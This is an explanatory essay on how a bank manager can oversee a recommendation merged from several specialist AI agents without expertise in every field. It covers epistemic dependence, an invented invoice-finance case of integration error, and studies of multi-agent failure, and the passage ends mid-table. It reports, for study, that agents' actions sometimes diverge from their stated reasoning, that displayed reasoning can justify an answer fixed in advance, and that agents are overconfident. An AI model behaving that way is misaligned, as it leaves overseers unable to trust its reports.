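# Human oversight of combined conclusions from specialist AI agents when no reviewer knows every field

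## Specialist agents, the person who approves, and a worked case

Human oversight of AI means that a person can examine what an AI system produces, and can change it or stop it. Banks and other regulated firms often keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve the system's output, or can change it, before it takes effect. This is easiest to defend when the person could have done the work unaided. An experienced fraud investigator reviewing an AI's draft on a fraud case knows what a thorough one looks like. It is harder to defend when several AI systems, each working in a different field, contribute to a single recommendation. One may have checked a customer for financial crime, another examined the accounts, and a third reviewed the terms of the product. Few people know all three fields, and the person who must approve the recommendation may know only one.

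### From one agent to several

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a task in several steps, using tools and data, with limited human direction. It is usually built around a large language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text that can read documents and write prose. On its own, the model answers a prompt and stops. In *AI and the future of retail financial services*, a review for the board of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA, the UK regulator of financial firms' conduct), Mills (2026) says the change from model to agent comes from the tools, workflows and permissions that firms connect to the model. With these, the system can pursue a goal through steps that nobody listed beforehand.

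Suppose a bank asks an agent to check whether a company's unpaid invoices are genuine. The agent might open the sales ledger, pick out the largest invoices, look for the matching delivery notes, fail to find two of them, search a second folder, and write up the result. It would take different steps with a different company's papers. Older automation follows the same fixed rules every time, though people now often call that agentic too. Mills thinks the term is losing its meaning, and keeps it for systems that choose their own approach and tools and decide when to ask a person for input.

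Firms can also combine agents. An orchestrating agent splits a task and gives each part to a specialist agent, which is an AI agent with the instructions, data and tools of one field. A financial-crime agent might have access to sanctions lists and news archives, and an accounting agent to the customer's ledger. Each returns a specialist report, which is a finding together with its evidence. The orchestrating agent then merges the reports into a combined conclusion, which is one recommendation, usually with a short explanation, for a person to accept or refuse. Only their instructions, data and tools make these agents specialists. Two of them may run on the same language model, and neither has the years of practice or the professional standing that the word "specialist" implies in a person.

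The consultancy McKinsey describes such a division of labour in *How agentic AI can change the way banks fight financial crime*. Its "squads" include agents that read balance sheets and company documents to work out who ultimately owns a customer, agents that keep the data in order, agents that analyse transactions and counterparties, and a critic agent that reviews the output and can rerun a step after a minor fault such as a badly formatted input. McKinsey recommends clear boundaries between the agents and a defined procedure for each handover. It claims that one practitioner can typically supervise 20 or more agents, and that people should step in only for the most complex exceptions, typically fewer than 15 to 20 per cent of the total. These figures are better evidence of what firms are being sold than of what works, because McKinsey advises banks on such projects and does not name the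 banks behind the figures.

*Co-Investigator AI* (2025), a research prototype, has a similar structure. Separate agents plan the work, detect the type of crime, gather outside intelligence and check the result against compliance requirements. Human investigators then revise the draft.

In both examples, every agent works on financial crime, even when it is reading a balance sheet, so a financial-crime investigator can read the whole output as an expert. The investigator can no longer do this once the group includes an agent that judges the accounting itself and another that applies the terms of a loan.

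### The people around the agents

A reviewer is the person who examines a combined conclusion before it takes effect. A domain expert is someone who can do the work of one field unaided. An accountable manager is the named person who answers to the regulator for the outcome, whether or not they reviewed the case. In a small firm, one person may be all three. In a large bank, the accountable manager may oversee thousands of decisions a year and read almost none of the files, while the reviewer reads files all day and is a domain expert in one of the fields the files cover.

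Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) will expect a firm to be able to explain who oversees its AI models day to day and who is ultimately accountable for deploying them, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026). Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, told Reuters for *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) that agents would also come under the existing senior managers regime, which makes named individuals personally responsible. Neither expectation requires the reviewer to be an expert in every field the agents cover.

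Regulated firms also spread responsibility across three "lines of defence". The first is the business itself, the people who serve customers, sell products and take on risk. The second is the risk and compliance functions, which interpret the rules, set limits and monitor whether the business keeps to them. The third is internal audit, which tests whether the other two are doing their jobs. At a bank, for example, a lending manager is in the first line. The second would ordinarily set the limit on lending to any one debtor, and an auditor from the third might check the file a year later to see whether anyone applied it.

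Mills expects AI to carry out customer operations in the first line, support monitoring and policy interpretation in the second, and support testing in the third. The second line has been the slowest to accept it. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records that participants at its late 2025 roundtables with banks and insurers described risk functions as cautious but disagreed about whether they were too cautious. Part of the difficulty was technical, because risk teams have traditionally validated a model by understanding how its inputs lead to its outputs, and several participants thought this untenable for generative and agentic systems. They wanted more weight on testing, monitoring and limits around outcomes. If model risk specialists cannot trace how an agent reached its finding, a lending manager with a queue of cases will not be able to either.

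A firm files a suspicious activity report, or SAR, with the authorities (in the UK, the National Crime Agency) when it knows or suspects that someone is laundering money or financing terrorism. The report sets out who the customer is, what happened and why the firm is suspicious. The firm does not have to prove a crime. Drafting a SAR takes a good deal of reading and writing, which makes it an obvious job for an agent, but an unsupported or missing report can have serious consequences. In KPMG's *Scaling agentic AI in financial compliance*, a financial-crime specialist at an unnamed large bank insists that a computer cannot be the last actor in the record of a SAR decision, and calls this a regulatory reality. So a person signs, though how much that person has to know in order to sign is a separate question.

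### Five roles for the human

"Human in the loop" covers very different amounts of involvement. Researchers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this work back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea vehicles. Mills uses a five-level scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng and colleagues, 2025), which names each level after the role left to the human. The examples below come from Mills and concern risk and compliance work.

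| Human role | Division of work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The person uses AI as a tool, on demand | An analyst asks for a summary of a customer's identity file |
| Collaborator | Person and AI plan and act together | An investigator and the AI jointly build a money-laundering case file |
| Consultant | AI compares options and recommends; the person decides | AI recommends lending decisions for small firms; underwriters guide the edge cases |
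| Approver | AI prepares an action; the person authorises it | AI investigates suspicious activity and drafts the SAR; an analyst approves the filing |
| Observer | AI acts continuously within agreed limits; the person monitors outcomes | AI adapts its detection strategies; people watch for drift |

Mills's review describes the middle role in two ways. In the summary, the AI recommends and the human decides, but elsewhere the AI leads and the human gives guidance. The second version is closer to the original, in which the agent leads the work and consults the user for expertise and preferences. A consultant in that sense contributes knowledge the agent lacks, while an approver gives permission. A manager who receives a finished recommendation and an "approve" button could formally fit either description, and which one is accurate depends on whether the manager knows anything that could change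 the answer. For the approver level, Feng and colleagues leave open how to prevent "user disengagement and meaningless approvals".

Mills considers full autonomy unlikely to suit either the current rules or British public opinion, and does not predict that every task will reach the end of this scale. Routine and easily reversed work will probably move furthest. Stronger controls will remain for high-value decisions and those that materially affect a customer, which include a larger loan to a business.

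### How far firms have gone

The best recent figures for the UK come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint survey with the FCA published on 26 October. Of the 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and others that responded, 86% were using AI, compared with 75% in 2024, although the regulators warned that changes in the respondents and in the scope of the questions limit the comparison. Only 105 firms completed the full survey, which included detailed questions on agents, and the percentages for agents refer to those firms. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), the results describe the firms that took part and cannot be taken to represent the whole sector.

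Of those 105 firms, 80% had deployed AI agents and a further 14% planned to within a year, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Firms could report more than one type of agent. 80% of them used agents that support a human decision, 46% used agents that execute actions within predefined rules, and 22% used agents with conditional autonomy, which need human approval for certain actions. Only 2% (about two firms) reported agents with broad autonomy, which can initiate and carry out actions with little real-time human involvement.

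Even counting plans for the coming year, no more than 9% of firms expected to use agents for the decisions that matter most to customers: approving customer outcomes, executing trades or initiating payments. British firms in 2026 therefore typically have an agent recommend and a person decide, so oversight depends almost entirely on what that person can notice.

These numbers vary widely with the definition of an agent. CIO Dive cites a report from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, in which 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those firms gave them autonomy. *An eye on AI in financial services*, from the law firm Burges Salmon, summarises a global survey that puts only about 21% of firms beyond the pilot stage. These figures probably do not all describe the same thing. The Bank and FCA figures deserve more weight for British firms because they separate grades of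 autonomy, whereas a yes-or-no answer would not distinguish an agent that drafts text from one that makes payments.

Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) also reports that human approval and review before launch were common, while monitoring after launch was much less so. For systems built in-house, 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding. For systems bought from outside, 24% did, and most firms relied on the supplier's assurances and contract terms. A reviewer working with a bought-in agent may therefore have no colleague who can explain how it reaches its findings.

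None of these categories counts the fields that a group of agents spans, and there is little public evidence on this. Mills reports that some firms said they had already introduced multi-agent systems across internal processes, and expects such systems to extend across product design, risk, compliance and assurance, but names no firm and gives no results. The Bank of England is one named institution with a published count of its agents. Its chief technology officer, Simon Bullers, said that it had given AI to every colleague in every department, and Technology Record's *Agentic AI marks new operational phase for financial services* reports that it has 2,000 agents, with 5,000 expected, across 5,800 employees. Running many agents across departments is not the same as having them merge their findings into one decision, so the case below is best read as a plausible next step for firms that already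 run agents separately in each field.

### The importer

The following case is invented. An importer of consumer electronics sells to retailers, which pay some weeks after delivery. To cover the wait, the importer uses invoice finance, in which its bank advances money against unpaid invoices and recovers it as the retailers pay. The unpaid invoices are the importer's receivables, and the retailers are its debtors. The bank currently caps its advances at £2m, and the importer asks it to raise the cap to £5m.

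The bank's orchestrating agent splits the request among three specialist agents.

The financial-crime agent searches for sanctions and for adverse media, the banking term for news reports that link a customer to crime or other misconduct. It finds no match.

The accounting agent compares the receivables in the importer's books with the underlying documents and finds that invoices support them.

The product agent checks the request against the terms of the bank's invoice-finance product. One of those terms is a concentration limit, under which no debtor may account for more than 25% of the receivables. The limit is meant to keep the bank from losing a large part of its security if one retailer fails. The agent finds that every debtor is below 25%.

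The orchestrating agent merges the three reports and recommends approval. Its recommendation goes to the reviewer, a manager who trained in lending and is a domain expert in that part of the case, but has never worked as a financial-crime investigator or an accountant. Whether the reviewer is also the accountable manager depends on how the bank has allocated responsibilities. On the survey's scale, this is decision support, the least autonomous and most common kind of agent.

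The manager can open all three specialist reports, which are fluent, cite their evidence and do not contradict one another. The bank's procedure requires a human decision, and a click would satisfy it. Mills argues that pointing to a person "in the loop" will not be enough, and that firms must be clear about what the person is expected to do, what information they receive and when they can intervene. Before the bank can write any of that down for the importer's request, it must first establish what grounds this manager could have for believing the recommendation correct.

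## What it means to judge work in a field one does not know

When the manager reviews the accounting agent's finding that invoices support the importer's receivables, "review" can mean four different things.

| Act | With the accounting report | Does it take accounting knowledge? |
|---|---|---|
| Check the claim from one's own knowledge | Go through the ledger and invoices and form a view on whether the debts are genuine | Yes |
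| Judge whether the source is reliable | Ask how often the agent has been right about similar ledgers, and who tested it | Little, if someone has kept the results |
| Check that the agent followed the procedure | Confirm that it used the current ledger and sampled as many invoices as the bank requires | Little, given a checklist |
| Accept responsibility | Sign the approval and answer for it later | None |

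The manager can do all four with the product report, because concentration limits are part of lending and the percentages are easy to calculate from a list of debtors. With the accounting and financial-crime reports, the manager can do only the last three. *Claude for Excel is Transformative for Basic Spreadsheet Modeling and Analysis* (2026) describes the same problem with spreadsheets, where a beginner might be unable to evaluate a model that an AI has built and would have to take its results on trust.

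The last three acts can all go well even when the claim is false. An agent with an excellent record can be wrong this time, and it can complete every required step but misread what it finds. The manager may still have good reason to believe the report.

### Believing an expert without the expert's reasons

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argues that it can be rational to believe a claim without having the evidence for it. He begins with his own beliefs of this kind, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. Suppose that A has evidence for a claim and B has none. B may still have good reasons to believe that A has good reasons for the claim, for example because B knows that A has carried out the necessary inquiry. Hardwig holds that B's belief in the claim is then rational, even if B could never carry out the inquiry, assess its results or understand them.

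Hardwig's main argument is that it would be absurd to count beliefs as rational only when the believer holds the evidence for them. In a complex society, far more evidence bears on a person's beliefs than that person could ever learn, so people would become less rational as their society learned more. Someone who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with crude and untested beliefs. Hardwig therefore thinks that a layperson usually ought to defer to experts. A layperson can raise an objection, but only an expert can tell whether it is a good one.

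However, B's reasons for trusting A add nothing to the evidence for the claim itself, so a chain of trust must end with someone who has that evidence. If a manager relies on a colleague who relies on the accounting agent, the bank's only evidence is still what the agent found in the ledger.

Hardwig also allows exceptions. A layperson may refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer, is lying or is covering for colleagues. When the experts are divided, the layperson should suspend judgement if possible. Hardwig admits that laypeople will catch only the more obvious frauds and incompetents. He might suspect that his own doctor is incompetent, but to confirm it he would generally have to know what doctors know. He could ask other doctors, but then he would be relying on them.

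Hardwig's A is a person with beliefs, and philosophers disagree about whether an AI system has any. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) contrasts theories that require an authority to hold beliefs and be able to give reasons with theories that require it only to be better placed to supply reliable knowledge. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) takes a view of the second kind, under which a system that reliably tracks the truth can produce justified outputs without understanding them. On that view, Hardwig's argument applies to AI agents too, but the manager needs evidence that the agent is reliable on this kind of question.

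### Five kinds of evidence about a specialist

Alvin Goldman, another philosopher, thought that lay people's trust in experts need not be as blind as Hardwig made it seem. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe, and considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. Some of this evidence is harder for the importer's manager to use, because there is only one agent in each field.

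Goldman divides the statements in an expert's argument into exoteric ones, which a novice may be able to check, and esoteric ones, which a novice cannot. The manager can confirm that the total in the accounting report matches the ledger the importer submitted, but without accounting training cannot check whether the importer recorded its sales in the right period. A novice can also compare how two experts argue. If one answers every objection and the other answers none, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that speed and polish are poor signs of expertise, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have both.

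Polish is even weaker evidence of quality when the writer is a language model. *A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* (2026) notes that these models can write fluently and confidently when the content is incomplete, unsupported or wrong. The importer's file includes no opposing expert who could expose a weak argument, and asking the agent to show its reasoning may not help. Marchal and colleagues warn that the step-by-step reasoning models now display can be a plausible explanation for an answer fixed in advance. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that such displays encourage users to see superior understanding in the system and defer to it. A manager who reads the reasoning carefully may therefore become more confident in the answer without having better grounds for it.

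Agreement among experts helps only when they are at least partly independent. Goldman shows this with probabilities. Let H be the claim that the ledger is genuine, and suppose that X and Y both accept it. The strength of their joint evidence is the product of two ratios:

(chance that X accepts H if it is true ÷ chance that X accepts H if it is false) × (chance that Y then agrees if H is true ÷ chance that Y then agrees if H is false)

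Suppose X accepts 90% of genuine ledgers and 10% of false ones. The first ratio is then 9. If Y is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently, the second ratio is also 9, and multiplying them gives 81. If Y copies X, it agrees whether or not the ledger is genuine, so the second ratio is 1 and the total stays at 9, even though Y is as accurate as X. This matters whenever a firm uses one AI system to check another. The importer's three reports answer different questions, so they do not agree in this sense, and the absence of bad news about the company is not a second opinion on its invoices.

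Goldman counts credentials as third-party appraisal, because a degree or licence records the judgement of people who know the field. Less such appraisal is available for agents. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) point out that benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, show what an agent can do on the tasks they contain, but do not by themselves show whether it can withstand deliberate manipulation or whether people can follow its reasoning. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues that, for the kinds of question it considers, no credible independent infrastructure exists for evaluating AI systems' performance, that companies "cannot credibly grade their own homework", and that regulators rarely have the expertise to design the criteria. The paper also proposes its own evaluation system, which is a motive for stressing the gap.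 A bank could fill part of the gap by having its accountants score the accounting agent on old ledgers, and the manager could use the scores without being an accountant.

Evidence about an expert's interests is often the easiest for a novice to get. Goldman cites a comparison of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. An agent has no fee or career at stake, and Lange counts this in its favour. But its supplier wants to sell it, and the bank may have written its instructions to limit how many cases it flags. Such a bias would affect every file, so the manager would have no unbiased file to compare with the rest.

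Goldman thinks a track record may be the best evidence. A novice can often use one because time makes it possible for anyone to check many answers that only experts could work out beforehand. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone there can look up and see. Similarly, the bank can check some of the accounting agent's answers, because a fake invoice will often come to light when no retailer pays it. The financial-crime agent's answers are harder to check. If it overlooks a news report about a customer, the file looks the same as one with nothing to find, perhaps for years.

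A track record also has to be long to mean much. An agent that is wrong in one case out of a hundred still has about a one-in-twenty chance of getting 300 in a row right. The record must also come from the same agent doing the same work. An accountant who moves to another bank keeps their training, but an agent can keep its name while the supplier replaces the underlying model, the bank rewrites its prompt, or a manager starts sending it a different type of customer. Some of the old record may still apply after such a change, but nobody can say how much until they test the agent again. Marchal and colleagues suggest that agents carry verifiable credentials that include the model version, which would at least show the bank which system produced the record.

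### When to withhold trust

A good enough record might seem to justify complete deference. If the agent is more accurate than the manager, a manager who mixes in a personal opinion may only make the answer worse. Some philosophers conclude from this that an authority's judgement should replace one's own reasons entirely. Lange rejects this for AI, partly because a system's general success can lead users to assume that it has already considered everything they know. He recommends deferring by default to a system of proven reliability, but withholding or revisiting that deference in four situations:

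- the question lies outside the field in which the system has been validated;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees;
- the user has a reason that the system plausibly did not consider.

The manager can watch for the first two if the bank supplies a clear statement of what the agent has been tested on and a log of its mistakes. The manager can detect the third only if someone else has looked at the case. The fourth may come from the manager's own experience. Suppose the manager has heard that one of the retailers stopped ordering from the importer in the spring. The agent probably did not know this, and it may matter to the accounts, but the manager cannot tell how much. Hardwig would send the question to an accountant, which is possible only if the bank still has one available. Lange expects few current AI systems to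 meet his standard for deference easily.

### What missing expertise takes away from oversight

Suppose the bank's tests show that the accounting agent is correct on 98% of ledgers. The manager can then rationally believe each report. But a manager who approves every report catches no mistakes, and 2% of the findings are still wrong, as they would be without a reviewer. To lower that figure, the manager needs some way to tell which reports are wrong.

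*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) starts from the purpose of oversight, which it takes to be reducing risk. According to the paper, a person is effective at this if they meet four conditions.

*Causal power* is the ability to make a relevant difference. The importer's manager has it if a refusal stops the increase in the cap. A button that other people ignore gives the manager only what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option".

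*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are possible and what each would lead to.

*Self-control* is the ability to decide on a course of action and carry it out. People may lack it when they are severely short of sleep, or when their task is so dull that no normal person could keep their mind on it.

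*Fitting intentions* are intentions that suit the role. The manager has to want to reduce the risk, which may be difficult for someone who also has a target for new lending.

A reviewer who lacks expertise in a field mainly lacks epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues give the example of physicians, who are better at recognising a system's wrong diagnosis if they have substantial expertise in the disease. They add that expertise can sometimes increase causal power too. An accountant could correct the finding or name the document that would settle it, while the lending manager can only accept the report, refuse it or send it back. Self-control and good intentions do not depend on knowing accounting, so a conscientious manager can read every page and still have no means of noticing the error.

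Other information can replace some of the missing access. Sterz and colleagues ask for sufficient knowledge, but what counts as sufficient depends on the context, and they treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. If the bank tells the manager which kinds of ledger the agent handles badly, the manager can pick out those cases without knowing how to do the accounts. This will not help the manager spot a ledger that looks ordinary but that the agent has misread.

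Not knowing a field also affects the fourth act, accepting responsibility. Sterz and colleagues hold that a person who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible. If so, a signature alone does not make the manager morally responsible for an accounting error they could not have seen. They caution against using this as a legal definition, and a regulator may still hold the manager accountable. People may also feel less responsible when they have no meaningful choice. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study in which people oversaw a drone that crashed, participants without such a choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link to the crash than those who had one. The study varied choice, not expertise, but a manager who can only click "approve" is in a similar position.

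### Managers have always relied on specialists

An experienced manager might object that none of this is new. Before AI, a lending manager approved cases based on reports from an investigator and an accountant, and could not have checked either report. Auditors also use outside specialists and have written standards for doing so. If that was acceptable, it is not obvious why the manager should need to understand accounting now that an agent writes the report.

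The objection is right that a manager can reasonably approve work in an unfamiliar field, but the manager also relies on outside pressures on the specialist to do careful work. An accountant may hold a licence that a professional body can revoke, may be liable for negligent work, and has a reputation to lose. Marchal and colleagues write more generally that peer review, professional incentives and penalties for dishonesty support the credibility of human experts. These pressures work even if the manager knows no accounting, because they give the accountant a reason to look again at an odd ledger.

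Unlike its supplier and the bank, an agent has nothing to lose in this way. It may be hard to establish whether the supplier or the bank is at fault, and Syed and colleagues list harm with no identifiable liable party among the ways agentic systems fail.

A good specialist will also sometimes say "I do not know". This is especially valuable to the manager because, unlike an overall accuracy figure, it concerns the case at hand. Marchal and colleagues report that current models often misjudge the limits of their own knowledge and tend to be overconfident. Lange notes that AI systems do not show the hesitation and self-doubt that can alert people to a shaky judgement. A bank can instruct an agent to state its uncertainty, but it would then have to test whether the agent makes more mistakes when it says it is unsure.

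The best argument for trusting the agent is that testing can provide much of the assurance that licences and reputations provide for people. The bank can test the agent on a thousand old ledgers with known answers before using it on live cases, and repeat the test after every change. No accountant would agree to that much testing, and the agent does not get tired. People already trust calculators, which have no licence or reputation. The human safeguards are also weaker than they look, since a licence may rest on examinations passed decades ago and the cancer-drug figures come from research that people carried out and published. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) finds that three dimensions of human trustworthiness (integrity, competence and consistency) translate reasonably well to AI, but that a fourth, benign intentions, does not.

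The best reply in favour of the human specialist is that a test covers only the kinds of case it includes. A calculator does a narrow job in the same way every time, while an agent chooses its own steps and may meet a customer unlike any in the test. Even if nobody foresaw the case, a good accountant can notice that it is strange and then ring the customer, ask the manager what the bank intends to do with the answer, or refuse to sign.

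A well-tested agent may deserve as much trust as a person on routine work with many past cases and outcomes that are soon known. A human specialist has the stronger claim to trust when cases are rare or unfamiliar, or when mistakes stay hidden. The manager would therefore have better grounds for trusting the accounting agent on an ordinary importer than for trusting the financial-crime agent's clean result.

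The manager also has to approve the combination of the reports. Hardwig discusses combined work through a physics article with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in it. He sets out the structure of such work as a chain:

- A knows *m*, and B knows *n*.
- C knows that A knows *m*, and also knows that if *m* is true, so is *o*.
- D knows that B knows *n* and that C knows *o*, and also knows that if *n* and *o* are true, so is *p*.
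- E knows only that D knows *p*.

Hardwig suggests that in such a case perhaps no individual knows *p*, and only the group does. C and D each contribute a step of their own by knowing what follows from other people's findings. In the physics team, people did this work. A few of them drafted the article, and the team then met to argue over how to analyse the data. At the bank, the orchestrating agent takes D's place. It moves from "no adverse media, supported invoices, every debtor below 25%" to "raise the cap to £5m". The manager's reasons for trusting the three specialist agents, however good, do not cover that step.

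## How sound specialist reports can combine into a wrong conclusion

The importer's three specialist reports are each correct on their own terms, but the recommendation to raise the cap to £5m is still a mistake. Three retailers each owe 20% of the importer's receivables, and all three share a director with the importer.

The financial-crime agent came across this link when it looked up the people behind each company to search for sanctions and adverse media. The same name came up four times. Sharing a director is legal, and neither the sanctions lists nor the press connected this director with a crime. The agent's instructions were to report matches, so it reported that there were none, and the link stayed in its search log. The accounting agent matched the invoices with orders and delivery notes, and treated the retailers as independent buyers. The product agent applied the 25% limit to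 each name separately.

The three retailers are a related group that owes 60% of the receivables. If the bank lent the full £5m in proportion to the receivables, £3m would depend on companies that could easily fail together. The sales may not be genuine either. An order and a delivery note are good evidence of a sale when the buyer and seller have separate interests, because an independent retailer has no reason to confirm a delivery that never came. Somebody with influence over both companies could produce the same papers without moving any goods. The shared director therefore makes the documents much weaker evidence, though it does not prove that the sales were faked, since the owners of an importer may honestly own a few shops as well.

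This is an integration error, an error in how specialist reports fit together. It can occur even when every report is correct in its own terms. More accounting knowledge would not necessarily have helped the manager find it. Any lender who knew that the three retailers shared a director would ask whether to treat them as one debtor, but none of the three reports mentioned the shared director.

### The chance that every report is right

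A conclusion that depends on several reports is usually less reliable than any one of them, even if they fit together perfectly. Suppose the bank adds a legal agent to check that the bank could enforce its claim on the receivables, and each of the four reports is right 95% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all four are right is 0.95⁴, or about 81%.

Real errors may not be independent. If they all fell on the same difficult customers, 95% of files would be free of error. If no file contained more than one error, the four error rates of 5% would add up to 20%, leaving only 80% of files free of error. Any other pattern gives a share between 80% and 95%. Clustering therefore raises the share of error-free files, but it is a problem when one AI system has to catch another's mistakes.

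*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) shows that if errors are independent, the combined result of *n* agents fails at most *n* times as often as a single agent does. The paper then adds a hub that detects a fixed share of the errors. If the bank's orchestrating agent could catch and correct half of the errors, each report's remaining error rate would be 2.5%, and about 90% of files would be free of error.

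The orchestrating agent can also make mistakes. If it merges the reports correctly in 90% of the files where all four are right, the 81% falls to about 73%.

| Assumption | Files with no error |
|---|---|
| Four reports, never more than one error in a file | 80% |
| Four reports, independent errors | 81% |
| Four reports, errors always in the same files | 95% |
| Independent errors, then a merging step that is right 90% of the time | 73% |
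| Four perfect reports, then the same merging step | 90% |

The importer's case belongs in the last row because its reports contained no errors. A bank that spent its whole budget on better specialist agents could not exceed 90%.

These figures count files without errors, but a file with an error may still lead to the right recommendation if the error doesn't affect the outcome. They treat all files alike, although a fraudster will try to produce the kind of file that the agents handle badly. They also give a small overdraft the same weight as a £5m facility. A bank would find the 90% for merging hard to check, because it would need old cases in which somebody had worked out how all the findings fitted together.

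Industry members of a forum run by the Bank of England and the FCA wanted firms to test the whole AI system as well as its individual elements, and to be open about how the components interact, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). They noted that models can be updated independently. An update might improve the accounting agent's own test scores while changing what it means by "overdue", and the agent that relies on that word would keep using the old meaning.

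### Five kinds of integration error

There are at least five kinds of integration error. The examples below are invented, and in each one every agent followed its own instructions properly.

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Clashing definitions | One agent reports a customer's "exposure" as £3m, the amount it has borrowed. Another holds the bank's £5m limit, which covers everything the bank has agreed to lend, in this case £8m. The merged report puts the customer within the limit. |
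| Clashing assumptions | A valuation agent prices a warehouse for a seller who can wait a year for a buyer. A recovery agent takes that price and assumes a sale within three months. |
| A fact held by one agent that matters to another | A complaints agent reads in a letter that a customer is about to retire. An affordability agent, working from payslips, finds that the customer's salary will cover a ten-year loan. |
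| A caveat lost in summary | An accounting agent confirms a group's profits, except for one subsidiary that supplied no books. The combined conclusion is "profits confirmed". |
| A question that belonged to no agent | One agent values a factory, another confirms who owns it and a third checks the owner for financial crime. None has the task of finding out whether the factory is insured. |

The importer's file contains several of these problems at once. The product agent took "debtor" to mean a single company, but the purpose of the limit requires counting a group of related companies as one. The accounting agent assumed the buyers were independent, but another agent's log contained the fact that undermined this assumption. No agent was assigned to check whether the buyers were connected to the seller. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies failures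 that occur when agents deliberate over several rounds, and it allows more than one label per failure because several causes often act together.

Some of these errors are much easier for a reviewer to find than others. To catch a lost caveat, the manager only has to compare the summary with the original report, which takes patience but little knowledge of accounting. The manager can also spot conflicting definitions and assumptions if the reports state them. But the manager can't tell from the reports that an agent recorded a relevant fact only in its log, or that nobody asked an important question.

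In forecasting, estimates conflict if the probabilities of all the possible outcomes do not add up to 100%. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) took the estimate for each outcome of an event from a different language model. For the party that would win the 2026 election for governor of New York, the three estimates were 83%, 26% and 24%, a total of 133%. For the number of international health emergencies declared in 2026, the total was only 71%. Nobody could find the fault by reading one estimate. Adding the estimates exposes it, but a sanctions search and a sales ledger have no required total, so addition cannot check them against each other.

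Caveats have also been lost in tests. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of forecasting agents in which the later stages gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence. In another case, the agents criticised one another's forecasts and a correct minority view disappeared.

### Studies of agents working in teams

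The best-known study of these failures is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) by Cemri and colleagues, who classified what had gone wrong in traces, the step-by-step records of agents at work. The study grew over time. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes a version in which expert annotators examined five open-source systems on 150 tasks, while *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes a dataset of more than 1,600 traces from seven systems. Both list 14 types of failure in three groups. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), citing a version with just over 200 traces, reports that 41.8% of the failures came from how people had specified the system, 36.9% from misalignment between agents and 21.3% from poor checking of the result.

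The 36.9% covers much more than integration errors. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the same classification to its own agents and gives a finer breakdown. Misalignment accounts for 32.3% of failures, and the largest part of this, 13.2%, is cases where an agent's actions did not match its own stated reasoning. Cases where an agent withheld relevant information account for only 0.8%, and cases where an agent ignored another's input account for 1.9%.

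These low figures may not carry over to a bank. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that Cemri and colleagues studied systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace, so each agent has less to withhold. The paper proposes a separate classification of failures for agents that each hold private information. A financial-crime agent with its own restricted data is closer to this situation. Two of the types are "delegation without integration", which is closest to ignoring another agent's input in the older list, and "scope distortion", which is related to disobeying the task specification and becomes more acute when agents work separately. Withheld information is also hard for annotators to spot in a trace unless they already know that it mattered. These percentages are all shares of the failures that researchers found, so they do not show how often teams of agents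 fail.

Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone would not fix the problems, and compared the systems to organisations that have capable members but fail because their structure is flawed. In the version of the paper with 150 tasks, they also tried clearer roles and different orchestration, and found that these were not enough on their own.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of team to find out how much the structure matters. The study tested 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement, and kept the prompts, tools and computing budget the same. In an independent team, the agents work alone and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. A centralised team has an orchestrator that assigns the work and cross-checks the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debate with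 one another. A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also allows some direct discussion between agents.

The results depended heavily on the task. On entry-level financial analysis, a single agent succeeded 34.9% of the time and a centralised team 63.1%. On a Minecraft planning task, a single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time and an independent team only 17.0%. Averaged over all six task sets, using a team made almost no difference (−0.3%). Kim and colleagues explain that the financial questions split naturally into parts, such as regulatory news, company filings and operations, which agents can research at the same time. In the planning task, each step depends on the one before. The importer's request resembles the financial questions while the agents are searching, but once they finish, the meaning of one finding depends on another.

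| Arrangement | Tasks failed | Trace-level error factor | Context omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 53% | 1.0 | 15.8–25.2% |
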